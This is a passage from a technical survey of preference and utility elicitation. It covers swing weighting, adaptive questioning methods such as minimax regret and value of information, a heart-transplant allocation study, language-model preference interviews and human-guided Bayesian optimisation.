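where $K$ is the non-zero number that makes $u = 1$ when every attribute is at its best. Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) shows that the number of conditions to check is only as large as the number of attributes, and that each involves either a trade-off between two attributes or gambles on one. He applied the method to six attributes in a study of Mexico City's airport.

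If $k_1$ and $k_2$ are both zero, only the product is left. Medicine usually uses this form, multiplying the quality of a life by a value for its length. It implies that the answer to a standard gamble about a health state should not depend on how long the state lasts. In Bleichrodt and colleagues' 2005 experiment, however, students' median answer rose from 58% for 13 years to 72% for 38 years. When the students compared two gambles instead, their median answers were 16%, 17% and 17%, which fits the product form and suggests that a biased method can make a reasonable formula look wrong.

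### Swing weighting

Swing weighting is the standard way to find the weights in a weighted sum. Suppose the available flats have rents of 900 to 1,000 a month, commutes of 10 to 60 minutes, and floor areas of 40 to 60 square metres. The elicitor asks the person to imagine a flat that has the worst level of every attribute, and to say which attribute they would most like to move from its worst level to its best. They pick the commute, which gets 100 points. They say the same change in floor area is worth half as much (50 points), and in rent a quarter as much (25 points). Dividing each score by the total of 175 gives the weights.

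Many people would skip this and simply ask how important each attribute is. The same person might well say that rent matters most.

| | Rent | Commute | Floor area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst and best levels | 1,000 and 900 | 60 and 10 minutes | 40 and 60 m² |
| Weight from "importance" | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Weight from swings | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Flat A | 900 | 50 minutes | 44 m² |
| Flat B | 1,000 | 15 minutes | 50 m² |

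If we score each attribute in proportion to its distance from the worst level, the importance weights give flat A 0.60 and flat B 0.37, while the swing weights give A 0.31 and B 0.66. The importance weights imply that cutting 50 minutes from the commute is worth only 60 a month, but the person's answers about swings imply it is worth 400.

The person was honest about rent. If rents had ranged from 900 to 1,700, the swing in rent would have been eight times as large, and the swing weights would have been 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, close to the importance weights. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked students to weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for gas plants, and suggest that people have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance. But the optimiser doesn't have access to that range. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute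 Utility Measurements*, also found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than others, and that participants adjusted their weights too little when the range changed.

Fischer (1995) found that direct ratings of importance did not respond to the attribute's range. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* found that swing weights and weights from explicit trade-offs both responded significantly more than direct ratings. A good check is to turn the weights into a rate of exchange, such as 400 a month for 50 minutes, and ask the person whether they would pay it.

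### Choosing a functional form

The elicitor also has to choose a curve for each attribute. A common choice for money and years of life is a power function, $u(t) = t^\beta$, where a $\beta$ below 1 means that later years add less than earlier ones. The best-fitting $\beta$ depends on how we assume people handle risk. For the 24-year questions in the table of five methods, Bleichrodt and colleagues' best fit was 0.45 under expected utility, which puts half the value of 24 years in the first 5, and 0.73 under prospect theory, which puts it in the first 9. With trade-off answers, the elicitor can instead find points on the curve without assuming its shape.

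A more flexible form of utility function can fit more people, but it requires more answers. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) report in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that if utilities are assumed only to rise with each attribute, finding the best outcome takes exponentially many questions in the worst case. They used weighted sums for that reason.

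### Modelling the rules people describe

When people explain how they decide, they seldom describe a weighted sum. In interviews about who should get a kidney, some said that they cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Others counted the features in each patient's favour and chose the one with more. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, designed a model that can represent rules like the first. It gives each feature its own scoring function $h_i$, and the probability of choosing patient $a$ over patient $b$ is

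$$\sigma\Big(\sum_i \big[h_i(a_i) - h_i(b_i)\big]\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic. If every $h_i$ is a straight line, this is a weighted sum with the logistic choice rule. But $h_i$ can also jump at a threshold, flatten out, or ignore the feature altogether. In a more general version, the scoring functions can depend on the level of another feature.

Cousins and colleagues derive this form from a few assumptions about choice. One is that the order of the patients on the screen doesn't matter. Another is that the probability of choosing $a$ over $c$ follows from the probabilities for $a$ over $b$ and $b$ over $c$. A third is that the effect of changing two features follows from the effect of changing each one.

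They fitted the model separately to each of 55 people from Boerstler and colleagues' two kidney studies, with over 300 answers per person, and to five simulated people who followed rules from the interviews. The table shows how often each type of model predicted answers it was not fitted to.

| Model | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cousins and colleagues' model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
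| Weighted sum (logistic) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The new model predicts real people's answers barely better than a weighted sum does, but it can give a more detailed picture of how a person decides. In the first study, it suggested that one participant treated one dependent and two dependents almost alike, ignored past crimes, and considered the years of life gained only when a patient had no dependents. A weighted sum predicted this person's answers nearly as well (76% against 78%) but showed only that dependents and drinking mattered most and crimes hardly at all.

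The difference would matter more for patients with more than two dependents, the most any patient in the study had. A weighted sum gives a patient with five dependents five times the credit it gives a patient with one, while someone who applies a threshold would give both about the same credit. The new model has no data on five dependents either, but its shape suggests what to ask people next.

It is harder to say whether the model matches how people think. Cousins and colleagues knew the simulated people's true rules, so they could check that the model recovered the thresholds. For real people they had only the answers, which a weighted sum explains about as well as the model does. They have not yet tested whether people recognise the fitted rules as their own, and they describe their assumptions as closer to how people would like to decide than to how they always do.

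The model did not beat the alternatives for the simulated person who simply counted features. A likely reason is that no utility function can represent this rule. Consider three patients:

| | Decades of life gained | Dependents | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Patient B | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Patient C | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A beats B on two features out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Someone who counts features therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which violates transitivity. An elicitor who hears that a person uses this rule should show them a case like this one and ask who should get the kidney when all three are waiting.

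## Choosing the next question

Measuring a utility for every outcome takes more questions than most people will answer. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) studies a decision about prenatal testing with 108 possible outcomes. If each outcome's standard gamble took five questions, a woman would have to answer 540 questions, many about miscarriage or Down's syndrome. People tire and start making mistakes long before they have answered that many.

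A good decision rarely requires knowing the whole utility function. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* points out that the utilities of outcomes that can't occur don't affect a choice, and that some relevant utilities barely affect it. Adaptive methods use the answers so far to choose the next question, and stop when another answer wouldn't be worth the effort.

### Halving the range of one weight

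Suppose someone is choosing between flats with the same rent and cares only about the commute (60 to 10 minutes) and the floor area (40 to 60 square metres). We score each attribute from 0 at its worst to 1 at its best. The utility of a flat is $w$ times its commute score plus $1-w$ times its area score. The person's true $w$ is 0.62, but we know only that it lies between 0 and 1.

Each comparison tests whether $w$ is above a value we choose. If the person prefers a flat with the best commute and worst area to one with the worst commute and best area, $w$ is above 0.5. If they would rather cut 10 minutes from the commute than gain 12 square metres, $w$ is above 0.75. Testing the middle of the remaining range halves it each time.

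| Question | Value tested | Range left | Value tested after a wrong first answer | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.563 | 0.563 to 0.625 | 0.438 | 0.438 to 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.594 | 0.594 to 0.625 | 0.469 | 0.469 to 0.5 |

Five correct answers leave a range 0.03 wide. But if the person misreads the first question and answers the next four correctly, the range ends up just below 0.5, and no later answer can widen it to include the true weight of 0.62. All five answers fit a weight of 0.49, so the mistake can't be detected from them.

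A wrong answer distorts the estimate less when the two options are close in value. At the third question the two flats are almost equally good, so this person could easily choose either. A wrong answer would leave a range that starts at 0.625, only just above the true value.

### Cutting planes

With several weights, the possible combinations form a region instead of a range. If a person prefers an outcome with scores $x$ to one with scores $y$, their weights must satisfy $w \cdot (x - y) \ge 0$, which rules out part of the region. A cutting-plane method chooses each question so that the cut passes through the middle of the remaining region and either answer removes a large part of it. At best, an answer halves the region. Six weights that add up to 1 have five degrees of freedom, so halving the uncertainty in each takes at least five questions.

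Zilberstein and colleagues define the middle as the point that minimises

$$-\sum_i \log w_i \;-\; \sum_{a} \log(a \cdot w + \delta),$$

where each $a$ is the difference $x - y$ from an earlier answer. Every term becomes very large near one of the region's boundaries, so the minimum lies well inside. Their algorithm then constructs two outcomes that would be equally good if this point were the true set of weights, and that differ along the direction in which the region is longest.

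The number $\delta$ allows for error. An answer rules out only weights under which the chosen outcome would be worse than the other by more than $\delta$. This protects against small mistakes but not large ones. At a weight of 0.62, the first two flats above differ by 0.24 in utility, so a $\delta$ of 0.25 would keep 0.62 in the range after a wrong first answer, but that answer would then rule out only weights above 0.625.

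### Minimax regret

Suppose we have asked the first two questions, so $w$ is between 0.5 and 0.75, and that only three flats are available.

| Flat | Commute | Area | Utility if $w = 0.5$ | Utility if $w = 0.75$ | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 10 minutes | 40 m² | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.150 |
| Middle | 25 minutes | 52 m² | 0.650 | 0.675 | 0.075 |
| Outer | 45 minutes | 59 m² | 0.625 | 0.463 | 0.288 |

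Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, recommend the option with the smallest possible loss in the worst case. The maximum regret of option $x$ is

$$MR(x) = \max_{u \in U}\,\max_{y}\,[u(y) - u(x)],$$

where $U$ is the set of utility functions that fit the answers so far and $y$ ranges over the available options. Here the middle flat has the lowest maximum regret, 0.075, which occurs if $w$ is 0.75 and the central flat would have been better.

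The same calculation suggests asking next whether the person prefers the middle flat or the central one. They prefer the middle flat if $w$ is below 2/3 and the central flat if it is above. Either answer brings the maximum regret to zero, so we can stop after three questions, even though we may know $w$ only to within 0.17.

Boutilier and colleagues tested a version of this rule on a simulated car-rental problem with 26 attributes and about 62 billion possible cars. Each question was whether one component of utility was above the middle of its range, and the rule chose components that affected either the recommended car or the car that would cause the most regret. Average regret fell from about 18% of the best achievable utility to under 2% after 80 questions. A rule that always halved the widest range did much worse because it used questions on cars that didn't exist.

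The simulated customers never made mistakes. The rule also avoids any question whose answer could contradict an earlier one, so a real customer's mistake would never be detected. Repeating one or two early questions would be an easy safeguard.

Others have applied the same criterion to different kinds of question. Wang and Boutilier use it to choose standard gambles, and *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) extends it to reward functions for sequences of decisions. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) considers elicitors who must choose all their questions in advance. If the options form a discrete list, finding the best set of questions is generally NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that always works.

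### Expected value of information

Minimax regret takes no account of how likely each weight is. Chajewska and colleagues start from a probability distribution over utility functions, which they estimate from the recorded utilities of similar people. The value of a yes-or-no question is

$$P(\text{yes})\,V_{\text{yes}} + P(\text{no})\,V_{\text{no}} - V,$$

where $V$ is the expected utility of the best choice given what we know now, and $V_{\text{yes}}$ and $V_{\text{no}}$ are the expected utilities of the best choices after each answer.

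Suppose all weights between 0.5 and 0.75 are equally likely. The middle flat is then the best choice, with an expected utility of 0.6625. Asking whether $w$ is above 0.55 adds nothing to expected utility, because we would recommend the middle flat after either answer. Asking about the midpoint, 0.625, adds about 0.009, and asking about 2/3, where the central flat overtakes the middle one, adds 0.0125. Chajewska and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the most valuable question always asks about a weight where one option overtakes another. They look only one question ahead, because considering every possible sequence would take too long.

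The method stops asking questions when the expected loss from acting on its current recommendation falls below a threshold. The test used utilities that an earlier study had recorded from 51 pregnant women. The distribution of utilities was estimated from four fifths of the women, and the method was tested on the rest. It needed 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average with a loose threshold and 5.9 to 9.0 with a strict one, depending on the age assumed for the mother.

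With the loose threshold, the average loss was at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. But the largest loss was 0.28, compared with 0.087 under the strict threshold. Boutilier and colleagues make a similar objection to relying on averages: a recommendation that is good on average can still be bad for a particular person. For a decision as serious as prenatal testing, reducing the largest loss seems worth a few extra questions.

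Chajewska and colleagues also treat every answer as certain. They reduce the risk of error by asking easy questions. The probability in each gamble was on average 0.21 away from the point where the woman would have been indifferent.

### Allowing for wrong answers

A probability distribution can also deal with errors directly, by making some weights less likely instead of ruling them out. If we assume that one answer in ten is wrong, then after the person in the earlier example gets the first question about flats wrong, we still give a 10% chance to weights above 0.5. Each later question tests the value that $w$ is equally likely to be above or below, which is about 0.28, then 0.40, then 0.47. Three correct answers raise the chance that $w$ is above 0.5 to 18%, then 32%, then 58%, so the next question tests a value above 0.5.

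Allowing for mistaken answers means asking more questions. A common measure of a question's worth is its expected information gain, the average amount by which the answer reduces our uncertainty about the weights. An evenly balanced question provides one bit of information if people never err, but only about 0.53 bits if they err one time in ten, so we need nearly twice as many questions to learn the same amount. The logistic choice rule is more realistic than a fixed error rate, since people err more often on close decisions.

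Information gain is a better guide than the value of information if the utility function will have many uses, because it doesn't depend on which options are available today. If the person has to make only one choice, choosing questions by information gain can waste them on differences that would not affect that choice.

### Asking about heart transplants

The US allocates donor hearts through 68 priority tiers based on medical urgency, blood type and distance, and is reviewing this system. It already allocates donor lungs using a weighted score. To help set the weights, it asked people which of two patient attributes, such as blood type and distance, mattered more, all else being equal.

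Zilberstein and colleagues object that such questions confuse means with ends. A respondent may want fewer people to die on the waiting list without knowing which priority rule would achieve that. Giving hearts to the sickest patients may prevent deaths on the list, but some of those patients will live only a short time after the operation. An answer about who should get a heart therefore mixes what the respondent wants with what they believe a rule would do. Questions about a system's overall results avoid this and provide an objective that a computer can optimise. The answers also remain useful if the supply of hearts or medical practice changes.

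But this approach assumes that people care only about the overall results of allocation. Someone who thinks a heart should go to whoever has waited longest cares about the rule itself, and two systems with the same overall results could treat that patient differently.

With advice from clinicians, Zilberstein and colleagues chose six outcomes. The table shows one question from the study and the average weights they eventually found. Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call".

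| Outcome | Worst and best levels | Option A | Option B | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 5 and 22 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 0.37 |
| One-year survival among waiting patients who get no transplant | 50% and 100% | 53.5% | 67.4% | 0.28 |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 40% and 100% | 77.1% | 75.2% | 0.12 |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 20% and 80% | 62.6% | 57.2% | 0.09 |
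| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 20% and 80% | 26.0% | 26.8% | 0.10 |
| Average distance a heart travels | 1,000 and 0 miles | 854 | 805 | 0.04 |

Under the mean weights, B is better by about 0.08, and nearly all of that difference comes from survival on the waiting list. Under these weights, one more year of life per heart is worth about as much as four percentage points of waiting-list survival.

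The algorithm had two phases. It began with up to 30 cutting-plane questions. These narrow the weights quickly, but the method can stall before it reaches the required precision, so a "sieving" phase finished the job when necessary:

1. Start from a list of millions of imaginary outcomes, built so that the person's favourite has scores in the same proportions as their weights. Finding the favourite then reveals the weights.
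2. Remove every outcome that cannot be the favourite, given the answers from the first phase.
3. Draw a small random sample from the list, and have the person rank it through pairwise comparisons.
4. Work out which other outcomes must be worse than the top of that ranking, and remove them without asking.
5. Repeat the last two steps until the list is short, and then find the favourite by direct comparison.

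If the answers contain no errors, each round of sieving removes at least half the list on average, which limits the expected number of questions. To allow for errors, the algorithm also restricts how much small ones can add up when it combines several answers.

In simulations with six weights, the two-phase method needed fewer questions than cutting planes, sieving or minimax regret alone. A method based on binary search needed about as many questions, but the two-phase method had 30% less error when the answers were noisy. Noise still reduced accuracy considerably. At the highest noise level tested, the error stayed below 0.35, compared with a target of 0.05.

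### How well the weights fitted

Twenty-six people finished the questions, needing 39.8 on average (range 17 to 74). Each then answered ten more about randomly chosen pairs that the algorithm had not used. The weights fitted to each person predicted their exact answer 75.8% of the time, or 80.0% excluding pairs they called too close.

Zilberstein and colleagues also report 91.2% agreement when they allow errors of up to 0.1 in utility. That margin is generous enough that, by the mean weights, either answer to the example in the table would have counted as correct. The figure without this margin is more informative, though it doesn't separate disagreement due to a poor model from disagreement due to people who would answer differently on another day.

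Another 22 people gave up, after 8.3 questions on average, and the study excluded them. They may have been busy, or they may have found the trade-offs hard or objectionable, in which case the final weights leave out a point of view. The sample was also unrepresentative, since it came from academic communities and 14 of the 26 had doctorates. The results demonstrate the method but are not a guide to what patients or the public want.

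### Averaging utilities over people

A transplant system needs one objective, so Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' weights. If everyone's utility is a weighted sum, maximising the average function also maximises the total of their utilities. But this requires a common scale for different people's utilities, so Zilberstein and colleagues scaled each person's vector of weights to length one.

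The choice of scale affects the result. Suppose one person cares only about years of life, and another cares equally about years of life and survival on the waiting list. If each person's weights add up to 1, the average gives years of life a share of 0.75. If each person's weights form a vector of length one, the share is 0.71, because a person who divides their concern between two outcomes gets more influence. Neither scale is obviously fairer.

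An average can also hide disagreement. The mean weight for hard-to-match patients was 0.10, but the standard deviation was 0.16, so some participants must have given these patients far more weight than the average. People who know how the averaging works have a reason to exaggerate their preferences. Someone who wants years of life to have a weight of 0.6 can pull a lower average towards it by answering as if nothing else mattered. Zilberstein and colleagues mention alternative rules that are fairer or harder to manipulate, but did not test any.

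### From the weights to a policy

A computer worked out the best allocation of hearts for January to March 2019, using the average weights as its objective and complete information about which donors and patients would arrive. Zilberstein and colleagues then trained a neural network to imitate those decisions without information about future arrivals. They tested it in a simulator using data from real donors and patients from April to December of that year. "Greedy" in the table is a simple policy that gives each heart to the patient who is predicted to gain the most years of life.

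| | Existing policy | Greedy | New policy | Best with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year waiting-list survival | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
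| Average miles | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Average utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the hindsight optimum | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1 |

The new policy beats the existing one on everything except distance. Most of that improvement needed no elicitation, since the greedy policy already reaches an average utility of 0.92. The elicited weights raise this to 0.95, mainly through more transplants for the two disadvantaged groups. This gain is small on average but matters to the patients in those groups.

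The score of 0.95 is measured with the same utility function that the policy was trained to maximise. It doesn't show that participants would prefer the new system if they saw its results next to the old one's, which would be easy to ask them.

The study took its model of the world from records and a simulator rather than asking participants what they expected. That is sensible if the simulator predicts better than the participants do. But the years of life gained are estimates from statistical survival models fitted to US records from 1987 to 2022, and any errors in those models would affect both the policy and its score.

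### Interviews by language models

All these methods need someone to decide beforehand which attributes matter. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people to find out. They recruited 388 participants for three tasks: recommending articles, judging when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 interviewed some participants for five minutes, asking each person one kind of question: open-ended, yes-or-no, or about examples it had made up. Other participants wrote a description of their preferences or, in the article task only, labelled existing examples. GPT-4 then used each transcript or description to predict the person's answers to new cases.

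Interviews with yes-or-no questions produced better predictions than written descriptions in all three tasks, though the difference was not statistically significant for the moral task. Participants generally found interviews no more demanding than writing. Written descriptions fall short partly because people forget cases. For example, one participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu.

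Li and colleagues also looked for signs that the interviews had changed people's preferences. People who were interviewed and people who wrote descriptions said yes to each test case about equally often. This is reassuring, but the comparison would not detect changes that moved different people in opposite directions.

A language model that chooses questions on its own is less good at keeping track of what it has learned. *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 got a positive answer, asked a follow-up on the same subject, and then asked the same question again. The paper proposes choosing questions with an explicit statistical model of the user's preferences.

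*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar division of labour on people, with about 40 in each group. GPT-4 listed ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranked them by likely importance. A statistical model with one weight per feature then chose the comparison with the highest expected information gain under the logistic choice rule. GPT-4 turned that comparison into an ordinary question with two example articles, and the person's answer updated the weights. After five minutes of questions, each person chose one from each of 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles.

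The statistical model's questions led to better predictions than comparisons GPT-4 chose itself. The weighted sum also predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did from the same questions and answers. When GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions worked much better than either kind of comparison, but the full combined system still did best. The wording also mattered, since people did significantly worse when they had to interpret the raw lists of features. People's own rankings of the features by importance predicted their choices less well than the fitted weights, which is another reason not to rely on direct ratings of importance.

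The heart transplant study repeated the prediction test with newer models. Thirteen participants had explained some of their choices in writing. Zilberstein and colleagues gave these explanations and the earlier answers to three language models and asked them to predict the ten held-out choices. The weighted sum predicted 82.3% of the choices correctly. The language models predicted 64.6% to 73.1% correctly without the fitted weights, and at most 79.2% with them.

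The gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is only four answers out of 130, and two of the three models were small. The test also favoured the weighted sum, because the questions were designed to estimate its weights and every outcome was already a number. Still, the results fit those of Handa and colleagues. For now, it seems best to use a language model to find out what matters to a person and word the questions, and an explicit utility function to record how much each thing matters.

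Language models may also reduce the number of questions people have to answer. Zilberstein and colleagues mention 2025 research by Huang and colleagues that uses the models as stand-ins for respondents. A stand-in can suggest which questions are worth asking, but only the person can confirm its guesses. Open-ended interviews might be more valuable earlier, before the outcomes are chosen. The transplant participants could weigh only the six outcomes they were given, so we don't know what others they might have raised.

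## Combining expert judgement with Bayesian optimisation

The heart transplant study could test its policy in a simulator, but many decisions have no good simulator, and the only way to learn an action's outcome is to try it. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical materials problem as having 5 to 15 design variables, with each experiment taking days to weeks and costing hundreds to thousands of dollars.

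Bayesian optimisation searches for the best option in as few trials as possible, using a model it learns from those trials. People's beliefs can guide where it searches, and their preferences can supply a utility function for the results.

### The loop

The optimiser repeats four steps:

1. Fit a surrogate model to the results so far.
2. Use the surrogate to score every possible next trial. The formula for the score is the acquisition function.
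3. Run the trial with the highest score.
4. Add the result to the data and refit.

The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves. It starts from an average $m$ and a kernel $k(x, x')$, which gives the covariance between the results at $x$ and $x'$ and is larger for similar options. After trials with results $y$, the prediction for a new option $x$ is a normal distribution with mean and variance

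$$\mu(x) = m + k_x^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}(y - m), \qquad s^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_x,$$

where $k_x$ lists the covariances between $x$ and the tested options, $K$ holds those among the tested options, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise.

Suppose a farmer wants to find the best amount of nitrogen fertiliser, and each trial takes a season. Before any trials, they expect a yield of about 6 tonnes per hectare, with a standard deviation of 1. We use the kernel $e^{-(x-x')^2/5000}$ and assume no noise. Trials at 50 and 150 kg give 6 and 7 tonnes.

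| Nitrogen (kg) | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | Upper confidence bound | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.53 | 0.59 | 7.13 | 0.07 |
| 150 (tested) | 7.00 | 0 | 7.00 | 0 |
| 200 | 6.62 | 0.79 | 7.41 | 0.16 |
| 250 | 6.14 | 0.99 | 7.13 | 0.11 |

The upper confidence bound is $\mu(x) + \kappa\,s(x)$. With $\kappa = 1$ it picks 200 kg, which has a lower predicted yield than 150 kg but a good chance of beating it. With $\kappa = 0$ the farmer would repeat 150 kg forever, and with $\kappa = 3$ they would try 250 kg, where the model is least certain. If the trial at 200 kg gives 7.2 tonnes, the refitted model's prediction for 250 kg rises from 6.14 to 6.62, and 250 kg becomes the next choice.

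Expected improvement is the average amount by which a trial would beat the best result so far, $y^*$, counting a worse result as zero:

$$(\mu - y^*)\,\Phi(z) + s\,\phi(z), \qquad z = (\mu - y^*)/s,$$

where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. It also picks 200 kg. Some papers, including Savage and del Rio Chanona (2024), in *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems*, call the acquisition function a utility function. It measures how useful a trial is to the search, though, and not how much anyone wants the result.

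### Beliefs about where to look

Suppose an agronomist thinks the best amount is twice as likely to be 250 kg as 200 kg. The simplest way to use this belief is to treat it as a prior over the location of the optimum, $\pi(x)$, and multiply the acquisition function $a(x)$ by it:

$$a(x)\,\pi(x)^{\beta/t},$$

where $t$ counts the trials and $\beta$ sets how long the prior matters. When the exponent is 1, the prior doubles the score of 250 kg relative to 200 kg, so 250 kg wins by 0.21 to 0.16. When it is 0.1, the prior adds only 7% and 200 kg wins. Savage and del Rio Chanona point out that the expert gives this kind of prior once, before the search, and has no guaranteed say in any particular trial.

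CoExBO, which Masaki Adachi and colleagues published in 2024, asks the expert to compare pairs of options and say which looks more promising. A second Gaussian process, fitted to the answers, gives each option a mean $\mu_\pi$ and variance $\sigma_\pi^2$. Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications*, set out how CoExBO combines these with the surrogate's $\mu_S$ and $\sigma_S^2$. In a slightly rearranged form, the combined mean is

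$$w\,\mu_\pi + (1-w)\,\mu_S, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_\pi^2 + (1+\gamma t^2)\,\sigma_S^2},$$

and the combined variance is $(1-w)\,\sigma_S^2$. The acquisition function is the upper confidence bound of this combination. The expert counts for more where the data say little, and $\gamma$ makes their influence fade over time.

ColaBO, by Carl Hvarfner and colleagues, changes the surrogate's predictions instead of the score. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes it as reweighting curves sampled from the Gaussian process. If $\rho(f)$ measures how well a curve $f$ fits the expert's opinion, the new distribution after data $D$ is

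$$p(f \mid D, \rho) \propto p(f \mid D)\,\rho(f).$$

Suppose 300 of 1,000 sampled curves peak above 200 kg, and the agronomist thinks a peak there is four times as likely as one lower down. Each of the 300 then gets four times the weight of each other curve, and their share of the total weight rises from 30% to 63%. This changes the predictions for all amounts. A drawback of ColaBO is that it allows the agronomist to give an opinion only at the start.

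### Choosing between a question and a trial

Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski (2026), in *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization*, treat an expert's comparison as a cheap, noisy measurement. If $f(x)$ is the true result of option $x$ and $U$ is a known utility function, the expert ranks $x$ above $x'$ with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{U(f(x)) - U(f(x'))}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_c}\right),$$

where $\sigma_c$ measures the noise in their judgement. Comparisons and trials update the same Gaussian process. Suppose that after the first two trials the agronomist says that 250 kg would beat 200 kg, an answer to which the model gave a 29% chance. If utility equals yield and $\sigma_c$ is 0.3, the prediction for 250 kg rises from 6.14 to 6.77 and the one for 200 kg falls from 6.62 to 6.47.

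The method then chooses the question or trial with the highest value of information (the expected gain from a better recommendation) per unit of cost.

Haltia and colleagues tested the method on four standard mathematical functions, with a budget of 150 units, of which each trial used 5 and each comparison used 1. On the hardest function, which has six variables, the method reached 98% of the best possible utility, compared with 93% using trials alone, 87% using comparisons alone, and at most 81% for CoExBO. The method spent 95% of the first quarter of the budget on comparisons and 4% of the last quarter, when only trials were precise enough to help.

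Trials alone did equally well on two of the other three functions. The gains also depended on the utility function. When utility was the worse of two outcomes instead of their sum, the method averaged below randomly chosen trials on both functions tested. All the answers came from a simulated expert who knew the true function, apart from random error.

### Utilities learned from comparisons

Sometimes no instrument measures the result that matters. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, give the example of tuning a car's suspension for comfort. Preferential Bayesian optimisation handles this by having a person try two options and say which they prefer. It uses the comparison formula above, with a single unknown utility $u(x)$ in place of $U(f(x))$.

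The optimiser never observes $u$ directly, so it stays uncertain even about options it has tried. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) gives this as the reason the optimiser needs different acquisition functions. A common one, which *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) uses, picks the pair with the highest expected utility for the better option, $\mathbb{E}[\max(u(x), u(x'))]$. Another is the knowledge gradient, the expected-gain calculation that Haltia and colleagues use. In *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, Wu and Gardner (2026) derived an exact formula for the knowledge gradient when the data are comparisons, a case researchers had thought intractable.

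The method struggles with many variables. In Cercola and colleagues' test with ten variables, it ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while a version with a neural reward model in place of the Gaussian process completed all 4,000. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) found that searching locally, instead of over all the options at once, also helps when there are many variables.

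If the outcomes are measurable but the trade-off between them is unknown, it is better to learn the two parts separately. Zhiyuan Jerry Lin and colleagues did this in 2022 under the name preference exploration. One surrogate predicts the measured outcomes $y(x)$ of each option, and another learns a utility $u(y)$ from comparisons between sets of outcomes. The optimiser looks for

$$\arg\max_x\ \mathbb{E}\left[u(y(x))\right].$$

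The farmer might choose between a yield of 7.2 tonnes with 40 kg of nitrogen runoff and a yield of 6.8 tonnes with 20 kg. Their answer expresses a preference, which still holds if they move to another field. The answer to "Would 250 kg yield more than 200 kg?" expresses a belief, which may not hold there. The answer to "Would you use 250 kg or 200 kg?" depends on both beliefs and preferences, so an elicitor who needs them separately should avoid that question.

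*SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two-part structure to ethical tests of autonomous systems such as power grids and firefighting drones. Its acquisition function adds the expected information about outcomes, the expected information about utility, and the expected utility. GPT-4o makes the comparisons, following a written statement of a stakeholder's criteria.

### A chemist's trade-offs in drug discovery

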